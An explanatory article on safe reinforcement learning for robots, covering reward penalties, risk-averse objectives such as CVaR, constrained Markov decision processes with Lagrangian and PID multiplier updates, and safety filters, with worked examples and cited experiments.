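# Three ways to make robot reinforcement learning safe: changing the objective, adding prior knowledge and overriding actions

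## How a robot learns by trial and error, and where safety can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score for the outcome and adjusting its behaviour to score higher. The method is attractive for robots because engineers don't have to write out how to do the task, and they have no good hand-written solution for many tasks, such as walking on two legs over uneven ground. But the robot has to make mistakes to learn, and these can include falling over, stripping a gear or running into somebody.

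Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to limit this harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it by two aims, reasonable performance and respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means that a method can count as safe if the robot behaves safely once deployed, even if it behaved very unsafely while learning.

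The methods act in three places. Objective manipulation changes what the robot optimises, for instance by penalising collisions. Knowledge incorporation gives the robot data, demonstrations, models or constraints that it did not discover itself. External interference replaces or corrects an unsafe action before it reaches the motors.

### The learning loop

Leo, a small walking robot, has all the parts of the loop. Erik Schuitema built it at Delft University of Technology for learning experiments, and Koryakovskiy (2018) used it in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* to study how much learning damages a robot. Leo is 50 cm tall, weighs 1.7 kg and has seven motors. A boom keeps it from toppling sideways, but it still falls forwards and backwards.

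The *state* is what the robot can measure about its situation, which here is mainly the angles and angular velocities of its joints and torso. The *action* is the set of voltages sent to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the current state. On Leo, it does this roughly every 0.03 seconds. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. In one of Koryakovskiy's walking experiments, the robot gained 300 points per metre of forward movement and lost 1.5 points per time step, 2 points per joule of electrical work and 75 points for a fall. A fall also ended the attempt, which otherwise lasted 20 seconds.

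The learner does not maximise the next reward but the *return*, which adds up all the rewards to come and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and in that experiment it was 0.99. With a step of 0.03 seconds, a reward three seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 20 seconds ahead for about a tenth of one per cent. So early in an attempt, a fall at the end has almost no influence on what the policy does. A fall that is about to happen loses the robot as many points as it gets for walking a quarter of a metre, plus whatever it would have collected in the rest of the attempt.

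Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the return averaged over all the randomness in the robot and its surroundings. García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it ignores how widely outcomes spread around the average. The return is a sum of rewards, so it treats a fall as the same kind of event as wasting a few dozen joules.

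To improve, the learner has to find out what untried actions do. This is called *exploration*, and most of the danger comes from it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) explains that a learning algorithm has to choose actions with unpredictable consequences to learn about them. A very common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. García and Fernández observe that most such methods don't account for the risk of the actions they try.

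Without a preprogrammed controller to imitate first, Leo's gearboxes could withstand only about five minutes of learning. Koryakovskiy then compared nine exploration methods in simulation, averaging over 50 runs each, and found that none minimised both falls and gear wear. With ε-greedy, which took a random action 5% of the time, the robot fell about 3,500 times in a run and accumulated enough fatigue to wear out roughly 79 gears. A method that allowed only actions close to the previous one cut the gear count to about two, but falls rose to about 5,100, probably because catching a fall often requires suddenly reversing the motors. Smoothly drifting random noise produced the best walking of the nine methods, but also about 15,900 falls.

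With the purely greedy recipe, which added no random actions, the robot still fell almost 2,000 times. Reducing randomness therefore isn't enough to make learning safe, because an untrained policy's top-ranked action is not much better than a guess.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

*Training-time safety* is safety during learning itself. It can come apart from the safety of the finished policy in either direction.

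At the start of learning, under ε-greedy exploration, the simulated robot Leo could expect a gear failure after about 4.4 minutes. After learning, with the random actions switched off, this rose to about 11.7 minutes. Ending exploration helped, but the finished policy would still have broken a gear several times an hour. A finished policy is safe at most from the harms its designers took into account. The policy that walked best also lifted its feet high and brought them down fast. Koryakovskiy points out that the reward took no account of these heel strikes, so the robot would keep making them for as long as it walked.

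At the other extreme, a policy learns entirely in a simulator, where its thousands of falls do no damage and only the finished policy's behaviour matters. But simulators model friction, contact and delays slightly inaccurately, and Koryakovskiy reports that policies from simulation usually need further learning on the real machine. Safety during training is then a problem again, although the robot starts with a better policy.

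According to Puze Liu's talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, enforcing safety throughout training makes it possible to train on the real robot. However, it requires extensive knowledge of the constraints, the dynamics or a backup policy, and it does not scale to complex systems.

A robot that learns faster is not always safer, even though it spends less time making mistakes. In Koryakovskiy's test, the simulated Leo took longer to reach a fixed level of performance when it practised balancing before walking (1.70 hours instead of 1.21), but it fell about 2,800 times instead of 4,100. Learning time is therefore a poor measure of damage, and comparisons of methods should count the damage directly.

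### Three strengths of requirement

Designers who don't want to handle safety by subtracting points usually record unsafe events in a separate number, the *cost*. A simple version adds 1 for every collision. Designers' requirements for the cost vary widely in strictness.

The mildest requirement puts the expected total cost under a budget:

E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the usual formal setting for learning under a cost limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes maximising reward subject to safety constraints as a prevalent approach. The limit applies to an average, so a budget of 0.1 collisions per run allows a policy that collides once in every tenth run, and also one that collides ten times in one run out of a hundred.

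A stricter requirement limits the probability that anything goes wrong at all:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ

Under this rule the two policies above are no longer equivalent, because the first has a 10% chance of a bad run and the second a 1% chance. *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that applies this kind of rule during learning. It keeps the state within explicit limits with a probability fixed beforehand, despite random disturbances. The method needs partial prior knowledge of the system and assumes that the disturbances follow a normal distribution. It matters whether the probability in such a guarantee refers to a whole run or to a single step, because a 1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over a hundred steps if the steps are independent.

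The strictest requirement is a *stepwise constraint*, which must hold at every time step:

k(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 for every t

Here k is a function of state and action that is positive when the robot breaks the rule, such as the robot's speed minus the speed limit. The rule applies to each value of k, not to an average over time or over runs.

Shrinking the cost budget in the first requirement brings it closer to the second. If every violation costs at least 1 and there is no discounting, then by Markov's inequality an expected total cost of at most d keeps the probability of any violation at or below d. With a budget of zero, that probability is zero. However, a learner has to estimate the expected cost from experience, and limited experience tends to miss rare collisions.

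For wear on a gearbox, a budget seems about right to me as a description of what an engineer cares about.

 A person's hand beside a moving arm calls for a stepwise constraint.

### The carriage and the wall

An action that satisfies a stepwise constraint now can make it impossible to satisfy later. For example, suppose a carriage on a rail is 0.30 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², which holds until the next decision. The only constraint is that the carriage must not hit the wall.

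Suppose the policy picks zero, so the carriage coasts. It covers 0.10 m during the step and ends 0.20 m from the wall. Even full acceleration would cover only 0.11 m, so no available action causes a collision in this step, and a check that looks one step ahead would pass all of them.

A carriage moving at speed v that decelerates at b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/(2b), or 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 2 m/s². Before the step, the carriage had 0.30 m left, 5 cm more than it needed. After coasting, it has only 0.20 m and can't stop in time. Full braking from that moment can only reduce the impact speed to about 0.45 m/s, with the impact coming a little under 0.3 seconds later.

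A *recoverable state* is one from which at least one sequence of actions keeps the robot safe from then on. For the carriage the condition is

speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ distance left

The starting state is recoverable and the state after coasting is not. To find which accelerations are safe, apply the condition to the end of the step. With acceleration a, the speed becomes 1 + 0.1a and the distance left becomes 0.2 − 0.005a, so the carriage needs

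(1 + 0.1a)² / 4 ≤ 0.2 − 0.005a

Expanding and collecting terms gives a² + 22a + 20 ≤ 0. The roots are −11 ± √101, or about −21.05 and −0.95. The first is far beyond what the motor can do, so the safe actions run from −2 to about −0.95 m/s². The carriage must already brake at nearly half its full strength, although the wall is still three coasting steps away.

That leaves only about 26% of the range of actions safe. A policy that explores by picking actions uniformly at random makes a crash unavoidable almost three times out of four. Under ε-greedy with 5% random actions, if the greedy action is safe, the risk is about 3.7% each time the carriage passes through this state, and the chance of at least one crash over a hundred passes is about 98%.

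The delay also makes learning harder. After wrongly choosing to coast, the policy may brake as hard as it can, and the carriage still hits the wall during the third step. The penalty comes right after a series of sensible actions, so the learner needs enough experience to trace it back to the decision to coast.

Real robots have the same problem in more dimensions. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) makes this point about fast arm motions, where considering only the current decision step is not enough. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) states that methods that correct unsafe actions therefore fail in states where no safe action exists. One remedy is to ensure at every decision that a safe backup trajectory is available. For the carriage, full braking is the *backup controller*,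 a controller known to keep the robot safe when it starts from any recoverable state. Braking works because a carriage at rest stays safe indefinitely. Not every robot has such a convenient fallback, since a two-legged robot, for example, falls over if it freezes in mid-stride.

### Where the three families act

The robot's policy chooses a motor command based on the current state. The command leads to a new state and a reward, which the learner uses to update the policy. Each of the three families of safety methods changes this loop at a different point.

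Objective manipulation changes the reward, or more broadly the quantity that the learner maximises. For example, the carriage might lose 100 points for hitting the wall. The designer needs little knowledge in advance and only has to recognise a collision when it happens. But the penalty changes behaviour only after the learner has found out from experience what leads to collisions, so on its own it does not prevent the first crash.

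Adding prior knowledge acts on the learner and the policy. An engineer could record a few hundred approaches with good braking and train the policy on them before it explores, which would make a crash less likely. The engineer could instead build the −0.95 bound into the policy so that it can choose only safe accelerations. This would rule out a crash, provided that the numbers behind the bound are right.

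External interference acts on the motor command. The policy can still output zero acceleration, but a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors replaces it with −0.95. Protection starts with the first action of the first run, however bad the policy is.

García and Fernández divided the field into two classes rather than three. Methods in the first class change the optimality criterion by optimising for the worst case, weighing risk against return or adding constraints. This class corresponds closely to objective manipulation. Methods in the second class change the exploration process, using external knowledge or a measure of risk. The external knowledge can be initial information, demonstrations or advice from a teacher, and most of this is knowledge incorporation.

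Their scheme has no separate class for external interference. The closest is teacher advice, since the teacher may be a simple controller and, in some of the methods, supplies actions without being asked. Conversely, their scheme includes exploration guided by a risk measure, which does not fit naturally into any of the three families. The robot derives the measure from its own experience, so the method adds no outside knowledge, and it leaves the objective unchanged.

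García and Fernández concede that their second class includes the first, because changing the criterion also changes how the robot explores. The three families overlap in a similar way. Each method is classified by the part of the loop that the designer alters, but its effects spread well beyond that part. *Safe Learning in Robotics* reports that research has grown considerably in volume and breadth since the 2015 survey, and it uses four headings: safe exploration, risk-aware adaptation, constrained decision processes and robust learning.

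The three families are best understood as a working grouping rather than an established taxonomy. Koryakovskiy's thesis covers much of the same material but orders its methods by how much prior knowledge they need, from assumptions about the hardware, through a sequence of practice tasks, to an approximate model with a controller attached. Sorting methods by where they act is useful because it shows when protection begins and what has to fail for it to stop.

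Many methods fit more than one category. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) replaces risky actions and also penalises the robot for choosing them, so it belongs to both external interference and objective manipulation. Shielding checks the robot's actions against rules in formal logic. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) classes it as external knowledge, which is reasonable because somebody has to write the rules, but the rules take effect by restricting what the robot does as it explores. Knowledge and interference overlap in general. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that safety guarantees for learning robots draw on additional knowledge of the system. For example, a filter on the carriage needs the distance, the speed and the braking limit to compute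 −0.95.

A workable test classes a method as interference if the policy can still select an unsafe action that a later step has to change. By that test, ATACOM, which its developers present in Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, counts as knowledge incorporation. It uses the known constraints to construct a new set of actions, all of them safe, and the policy chooses only from that set. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) also reshapes the set of available actions, but its robot learns the limits from its own past actions while it learns the task. The label "knowledge incorporation" fits this method badly because the robot isn't given the constraints, and the limits it learns can only be as good as its experience.

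## Penalising danger in the reward

The simplest way to make a learning robot avoid danger is to take points away when something goes wrong, as Koryakovskiy did with the 75 points for each of Leo's falls. The designer doesn't need a model of the robot or a map of the room, only something like a contact sensor that registers the accident. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change either, because it still receives one number per step and still maximises the expected return:

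E[(r₁ − p·c₁) + γ(r₂ − p·c₂) + γ²(r₃ − p·c₃) + …]

Here c is the cost, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and p is the penalty, which the designer fixes before learning starts. (Some methods adjust it automatically instead.)

### The price of a crash

Suppose a mobile robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 extra points but carries a 1% risk of a crash. Without discounting, the expected gain from the shortcut is

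10 − 0.01p

Suppose a shortcut earns a robot 10 extra points of reward but carries a 1% chance of a crash, which is penalised by p points. The shortcut's expected advantage is 10 − 0.01p, which stays positive until p reaches 1,000. With a penalty of 500, the best policy takes the shortcut every time and crashes about once in a hundred trips. The break-even penalty is the gain divided by the probability of a crash, so if the risk were only 0.1%, the shortcut would stay attractive up to a penalty of 10,000. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't rule out crashes. To set it well, the designer has to know roughly how likely crashes are and what the robot gains by risking them.

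The break-even penalty rises if the crash is delayed, because discounting shrinks later penalties. If the crash comes 100 steps after the robot enters the shortcut, the break-even penalty rises to about 2,700 with γ = 0.99 and to about 38 million with γ = 0.9.

Under some conditions, a large enough penalty amounts to a ban on failure. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Safe Value Functions* for robots whose motion involves no randomness, provided that failure arrives within some maximum time once it has become unavoidable. For any penalty above a finite threshold, the optimal policy never fails if it starts from a recoverable state, and it collects as much reward as any safe policy can. In practice, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because very large ones can hamper exploration. Their theorem applies to the optimal policy, which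 a robot in training hasn't learned yet.

The result no longer holds when the designer is willing to accept some risk. In one of the paper's examples, a system can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave, collect a reward and fail. The risk budget allows it to leave one time in ten. With a penalty below 10 the best policy always leaves, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of staying and leaving scores the same, so the penalised reward gives the learner no reason to settle on one in ten. Similarly, if every useful step a walking robot takes carries some chance of a fall, a large enough penalty makes standing still the best policy.

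### Four penalties on a two-joint arm

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, measured how much the size of the penalty matters. Their simulated arm had two 10 cm links and moved in a plane. It had to reach a randomly placed target without touching a randomly placed round obstacle. At each step of 0.01 seconds, the arm lost points equal to its distance from the target and gained 2 points if it was within 3 cm of it. An episode lasted up to 200 steps but ended if the arm collided. They trained policies for 15,000 episodes with collision penalties of 20, 100, 200 and 1,000, and averaged each result over three random seeds.

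With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It rushed to the target to collect the bonus, and sometimes hit the obstacle and started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less often but stayed near its starting position instead of moving to the targets. The arm earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200, but collided half as often with 200.

The size of the bonus explains these results. A 20-point penalty cancelled out what the arm earned in ten steps at the target, or a tenth of a second. A 1,000-point penalty was more than twice the 400 points available in a perfect episode, so an arm that still had frequent collisions scored higher by hardly moving.

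Pham and colleagues also trained a simulated six-joint industrial arm, with a penalty of 100 and a bonus of 10 per step. That is again ten steps' worth of bonus. After 7,000 episodes the arm could reach its targets but had not properly learned to avoid collisions, and when they ran the policy on the real robot, it knocked down the balloon that served as the obstacle. They think that somebody could eventually design a reward that reduces collisions efficiently. Their objection is that the robot has to collide many times before it learns a safe policy, which is unacceptable on real hardware. (Their own remedy corrects the actions themselves.)

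A newer experiment suggests that the shape of a penalty can matter more than its size. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that the policy could not observe. The pillars' average positions never changed, so the policy could learn them from experience. Because the collision penalty was the same whether the arm cleared a pillar by 1 mm or 5 cm, and wider detours took longer, the policy learned to pass within about 10 mm of the pillars. This worked at the training radius of 3 cm, but when Hao increased the radius to 5.5 cm, the arm reached its goal without a collision in only 9.5% of attempts.

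Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 changed almost nothing. At 10, the average clearance grew to 17 mm and collisions at the training radius became rarer, but only two of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars. What worked was a charge for coming close:

charge per step = 1.5 × ((8 − d) / 8)²

Here d is the distance from the pillar in centimetres, and the penalty is zero beyond 8 cm. This penalty and a second term that discouraged passing over the top produced an average clearance of 48 mm and a safe success rate of 89% with the widest pillars. All 30 training runs succeeded at least half the time.

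Keeping farther from the pillars made paths about 19% longer, and the arm missed some of the farthest goals. Computing the penalty during training also requires the pillars' positions and radius, not just a collision signal, and these are easy to get from a simulator but harder to get in a workshop.

Hao also tried ending each attempt at the first collision. Without the proximity penalty, the policy then collided in every attempt, probably because it lost at least 0.05 points per step and only 0.2 for a collision, so crashing early lost fewer points than continuing.

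### Judging a policy by its bad runs

A penalised objective still averages over runs, so a policy can score well on it despite a rare disaster. Risk-averse objectives summarise the spread of returns differently. For example, suppose two policies each have ten equally likely runs. The fast policy scores 100 in nine runs and −50 in the tenth, when it crashes. The careful policy scores 80 in eight runs and 70 in the other two.

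| Measure | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 78 |
| Worst run | −50 | 70 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 64.8 | 77.8 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.02 | 46.6 | 77.8 |
| Mean of the worst two runs | 25 | 70 |

The mean prefers the fast policy and all four risk-averse measures prefer the careful one. They differ in what else they reward.

Under the worst-case criterion, the agent chooses the policy whose worst return is highest. García and Fernández consider this too restrictive in general, because it gives full weight to severe events that may never happen. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out that an autonomous car that must never crash would stay parked.

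Subtracting the variance is less extreme, but it also penalises outcomes that are better than average. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller gets a penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, and another gets 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first does better under one disturbance and equally well under the others. But adding the variance to the mean penalty gives 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second.

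Exponential utility replaces the mean return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return and a negative β makes the learner risk-averse. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. In the table it marks the fast policy down further than the variance does, because the exponential gives one very bad run more weight. García and Fernández report that it suits robots badly when they learn directly from experience without a model, partly because the best policy can change over time.

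The last row of the table shows the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, here the worst 20%. At α = 100% it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. The choice of α can change which policy ranks higher. The careful policy still leads over the worst six runs, by 76.7 to 75, but the fast policy leads over the worst seven, by 78.6 to 77.1.

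CVaR takes into account how large the costs in the tail are, whereas the simpler *value at risk* is only the threshold where the tail begins. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a controller with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion ranks as less risky under value at risk than one whose cost never exceeds 3, because the first controller's threshold is 0.01 lower. CVaR correctly ranks the second controller as less risky.

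For a single known danger, CVaR has much the same effect as a larger penalty. Deducting another 70 points when the fast policy crashes would lower its mean to 78, equal to the careful policy's. Unlike a larger penalty, CVaR also responds to bad runs whose cause the designer didn't anticipate, as long as they lower the reward. It would not have reduced Leo's hard heel strikes, because they didn't lower the reward.

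*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) tests the idea on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. Zeng and Dixit trained policies in simulation to maximise the mean return while keeping the CVaR above a moving floor, and compared them with a standard policy trained on the same reward. Each policy made 15 attempts in each setting. All of them succeeded every time on flat ground. On an unfamiliar ramp, the standard policy succeeded in 30% of attempts, the policy with α = 25% in 70%, and the more cautious one with α = 5% in 55%. On artificial grass with hidden cones, the most cautious policy did best, succeeding in 85% of attempts, compared with 55% for the standard one.

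The samples are small, but the gap on the ramp is large. The drawback of caution was that, at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the most cautious policy sometimes didn't advance at all on the ramp or when a cone trapped its foot.

Because no single α was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot try several policies and keep whichever earned the most reward. On the grass, this ruled out the most cautious policy, which kept the robot upright most often but earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the selection ignores risk. The earlier *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a single policy that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can change the risk level without retraining.

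### A small penalty behind a protective stop

A penalty worked better in an insertion task than in the two-joint experiment, which suggested a trade-off between recklessness and paralysis. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, trained an arm to push a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. Touching the board was part of the task, so they counted a collision only when the contact force exceeded a limit. The reward included 200 points for success and −10 for a safety violation, before weighting. They trained eight versions of the policy in simulation, which differed in how many force-controller settings they could adjust, then repeated the training without the −10.

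The penalty made learning faster and more reliable. One version reached a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and about 20,000 without it. Collisions fell in all eight versions, from an average of 386 per training session to 267. The drop varied between versions, with one going from 392 to 183 and another only from 457 to 451.

So a penalty doesn't necessarily slow learning. Here it was small compared with the reward for success, and it gave the learner feedback on collisions, which also ended the episode. Without it, some versions kept colliding and ending their episodes early.

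But a separate mechanism, not the penalty, protected the equipment. It skipped any command that required an unreachable position or would exceed a joint speed limit, and it ended the attempt when the contact force was too high. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues point out that this force check stops the robot only after a collision has happened. On the real arm, the two best versions still averaged 34 and 45 collisions per session while learning to fit a metal ring onto a bolt. The arm could keep training despite these collisions because it had a force limit and a controller that could yield on contact, but the same number of collisions with a person would be unacceptable.

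### Why the first crash comes anyway

Until the first collision, c is zero at every step, so the penalised reward is identical to the ordinary one. Two robots that start with the same policy and the same random numbers will take the same actions until they first crash, even if one faces a penalty of 20 and the other a penalty of a million. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't affect when the first crash happens. García and Fernández point out that, in general, a robot without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

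A robot penalised for crashing usually has to crash more than once before it learns to avoid it. In the shortcut example, the robot has a 37% chance of making a hundred trips without crashing, and until it crashes, it has no evidence that the shortcut is dangerous. Risk-averse objectives also require bad runs, because the learner can't estimate the mean of the worst 5% until it has seen some of them. A proximity penalty works better because it applies before contact, but the robot still has to come close to the obstacle to receive it, and an untrained policy may not stop in time.

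In recent robot work that relies on penalties, the early crashes often happen in a simulator. *OIL* (2026) trains the Digit V3 humanoid to handle objects using a collision penalty with a fixed weight of 0.5 and a bonus with a weight of 1.0 for bringing the hands close to their targets, then transfers the policy to the real robot without further training. *ConCent* (2026) penalises a simulated arm for coming too close to anything it doesn't need to touch, and ends the attempt if objects overlap severely. It then uses the result to train a separate model for the real robot. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) lets a simulated mobile robot continue from where it collided until it reaches a set number of collisions, which is sensible in a simulator but would be reckless with most real robots.

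Designers still choose many of these numbers by hand. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) sets a penalty of 3.0 for hitting the ground or the robot's own body and 1.5 for hitting objects in the scene. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) says there is no established method for this tuning, so success often depends on the designer's skill. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) instead adapts the weights during learning.

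Simulation solves the problem of the first crash only as far as the simulator resembles the real robot. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) replaces the reward with a fixed crash penalty whenever a simulated flight ends in failure, but uses a different reward for policies that will fly on real hardware. That reward puts less emphasis on removing small tracking errors and favours smoother commands, which the developers found important for reliable real flight.

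## Limiting expected cost through constrained optimisation

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how many points to subtract for a crash. In constrained optimisation, the designer instead limits how many crashes, falls or hard contacts the robot may cause on average, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

A budget is usually easier to choose than a penalty because it has a meaning outside the reward function. An engineer may know that a gearbox can withstand ten hard landings an hour without knowing how many points to deduct for each one. A budget also doesn't need adjusting when the reward changes. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, a fixed penalty becomes a tenth as large relative to the rewards, but the limit of ten landings an hour stays the same.

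Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how small the margin for error can be when guessing a penalty weight. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a smaller safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### The constrained Markov decision process

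A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of the learning loop. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a limit d. Every policy π then has an expected return and an expected cost:

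J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

C(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d. A designer who cares about both collisions and motor heat can define a separate cost and limit for each.

Linear programming solves the problem exactly if there are finitely many states and actions and the designer knows all the probabilities. A robot arm has continuous joint angles and friction that nobody has measured precisely, so it has to learn from experience.

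Discounting loosens the limit on accidents late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision, so a policy can stay within a limit of 0.1 while colliding in more than a tenth of its runs. Some implementations avoid this by summing the undiscounted cost over each episode.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines the return and the cost in one objective:

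L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. Each round of training has three steps. The robot first runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, which gives estimates of J and C. The algorithm then improves the policy on the combined objective. Since λd doesn't depend on the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, and λ plays exactly the role of a crash penalty. Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

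λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d))

K is the step size for updating the multiplier λ. Suppose the budget is 25 units of cost per episode and K is 0.01. If the robot's average cost is 40, λ rises by 0.15, and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding cost. If the average cost is 10, λ falls by 0.15 and the robot can pursue the task more freely. λ can't go below zero, because a negative penalty would reward collisions.

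In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable, so these algorithms are also called primal-dual methods. A large λ can make the policy updates dangerously big. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 9, for example, the return has a weight of 10% and the cost 90%.

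The scale of the reward still matters with this method. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the correct λ by ten, and λ may take a long time to reach its new value. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost term by the ratio of the two gradients, so that λ = 1 always gave return and cost equal influence on the policy update. Learning on a simple task was then almost identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

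### Why one multiplier can be enough

The best penalised policy isn't obviously the best policy within the budget. Suppose the shortcut earns 10 extra points at a 1% risk of a crash, and the budget is 0.005 crashes per trip. The best policy within that budget takes the shortcut on half of its trips and gains 5 points on average.

The highest value of L depends on the multiplier. At λ = 400, the robot maximises L by always taking the shortcut, which gives 10 − 400 × 0.005 = 8. At λ = 2,000, it maximises L by never taking the shortcut, which gives 2,000 × 0.005 = 10. Across all multipliers, the lowest maximum is 5, at λ = 1,000, where L is the same whatever the robot does. In general, the lowest maximum can't be below the best return within the budget, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. Here both are 5, so the gap is zero.

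Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for CMDPs generally, under two main conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must stay strictly below the limit. If costs can't be negative, the second condition, known as Slater's condition, fails for a limit of zero, such as a ban on all collisions, because no policy can go below zero.

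The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time the robot spends in each state taking each action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. So if one policy earns 100 points at a cost of 4 and another earns 60 at a cost of 0, some policy earns 80 at a cost of 2. A plot of the best achievable return against the budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, which is why the gap is zero.

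This argument covers all possible policies, including random ones. The gap is small for a neural network that can approximate any policy closely, but long horizons magnify the approximation error. If the action probabilities are off by at most ε, the time shares can be off by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times ε when γ = 0.99.

The gap can also reopen when the designer doesn't know exactly how the robot will respond to its commands and wants a guarantee that holds for a range of possible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive unless the range contains only one model. This matters for robots that train in a simulator with uncertain friction.

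The right multiplier, λ, may not single out the right policy, just as a fixed penalty at the break-even point may not. Finding λ is therefore not the only difficulty that constrained learning adds to ordinary learning, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the zero-gap theorem makes it look that way. When λ is just below 1,000, the robot always takes the shortcut and crashes at twice the permitted rate, so λ rises. Once λ is just above 1,000, the robot never takes the shortcut, so λ falls. The robot may take the shortcut about half the time on average over training, but its final policy can be to take it always or never.

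### Damping the oscillations

Even when the best policy is unique, the plain multiplier update tends to overshoot. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks when the cost reaches the limit, and the excessive penalty pushes the cost well below the limit. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when the penalty is too weak to keep the cost from exceeding it again.

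Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a controller that uses only this sum often oscillates. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term that responds to the current error and a derivative term that responds to its rate of change:

λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, C − C_previous))

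I is the running sum of C − d, which the algorithm doesn't allow to fall below zero. Suppose the limit d is 50, K_I is 0.01, K_P is 0.1 and K_D is zero. If the cost C is 60 and the running sum is now 200, the plain method gives λ = 2 and the proportional term raises it to 3. If the cost drops to 45 in the next round, the plain method still gives 1.95, but the proportional term lowers it to 1.45, so the penalty relaxes as soon as the cost is within the limit.

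The derivative term acts before the robot reaches the limit. It raises the penalty when the cost is increasing but doesn't lower it when the cost is falling. In the experiments it removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a person watching the robot more time to intervene.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals among hazards. With the plain method, the cost oscillated or slowly overshot the limit in most of the environments. A larger K_I removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With a proportional term, the cost settled near the limit and the reward stayed high over a wide range of settings.

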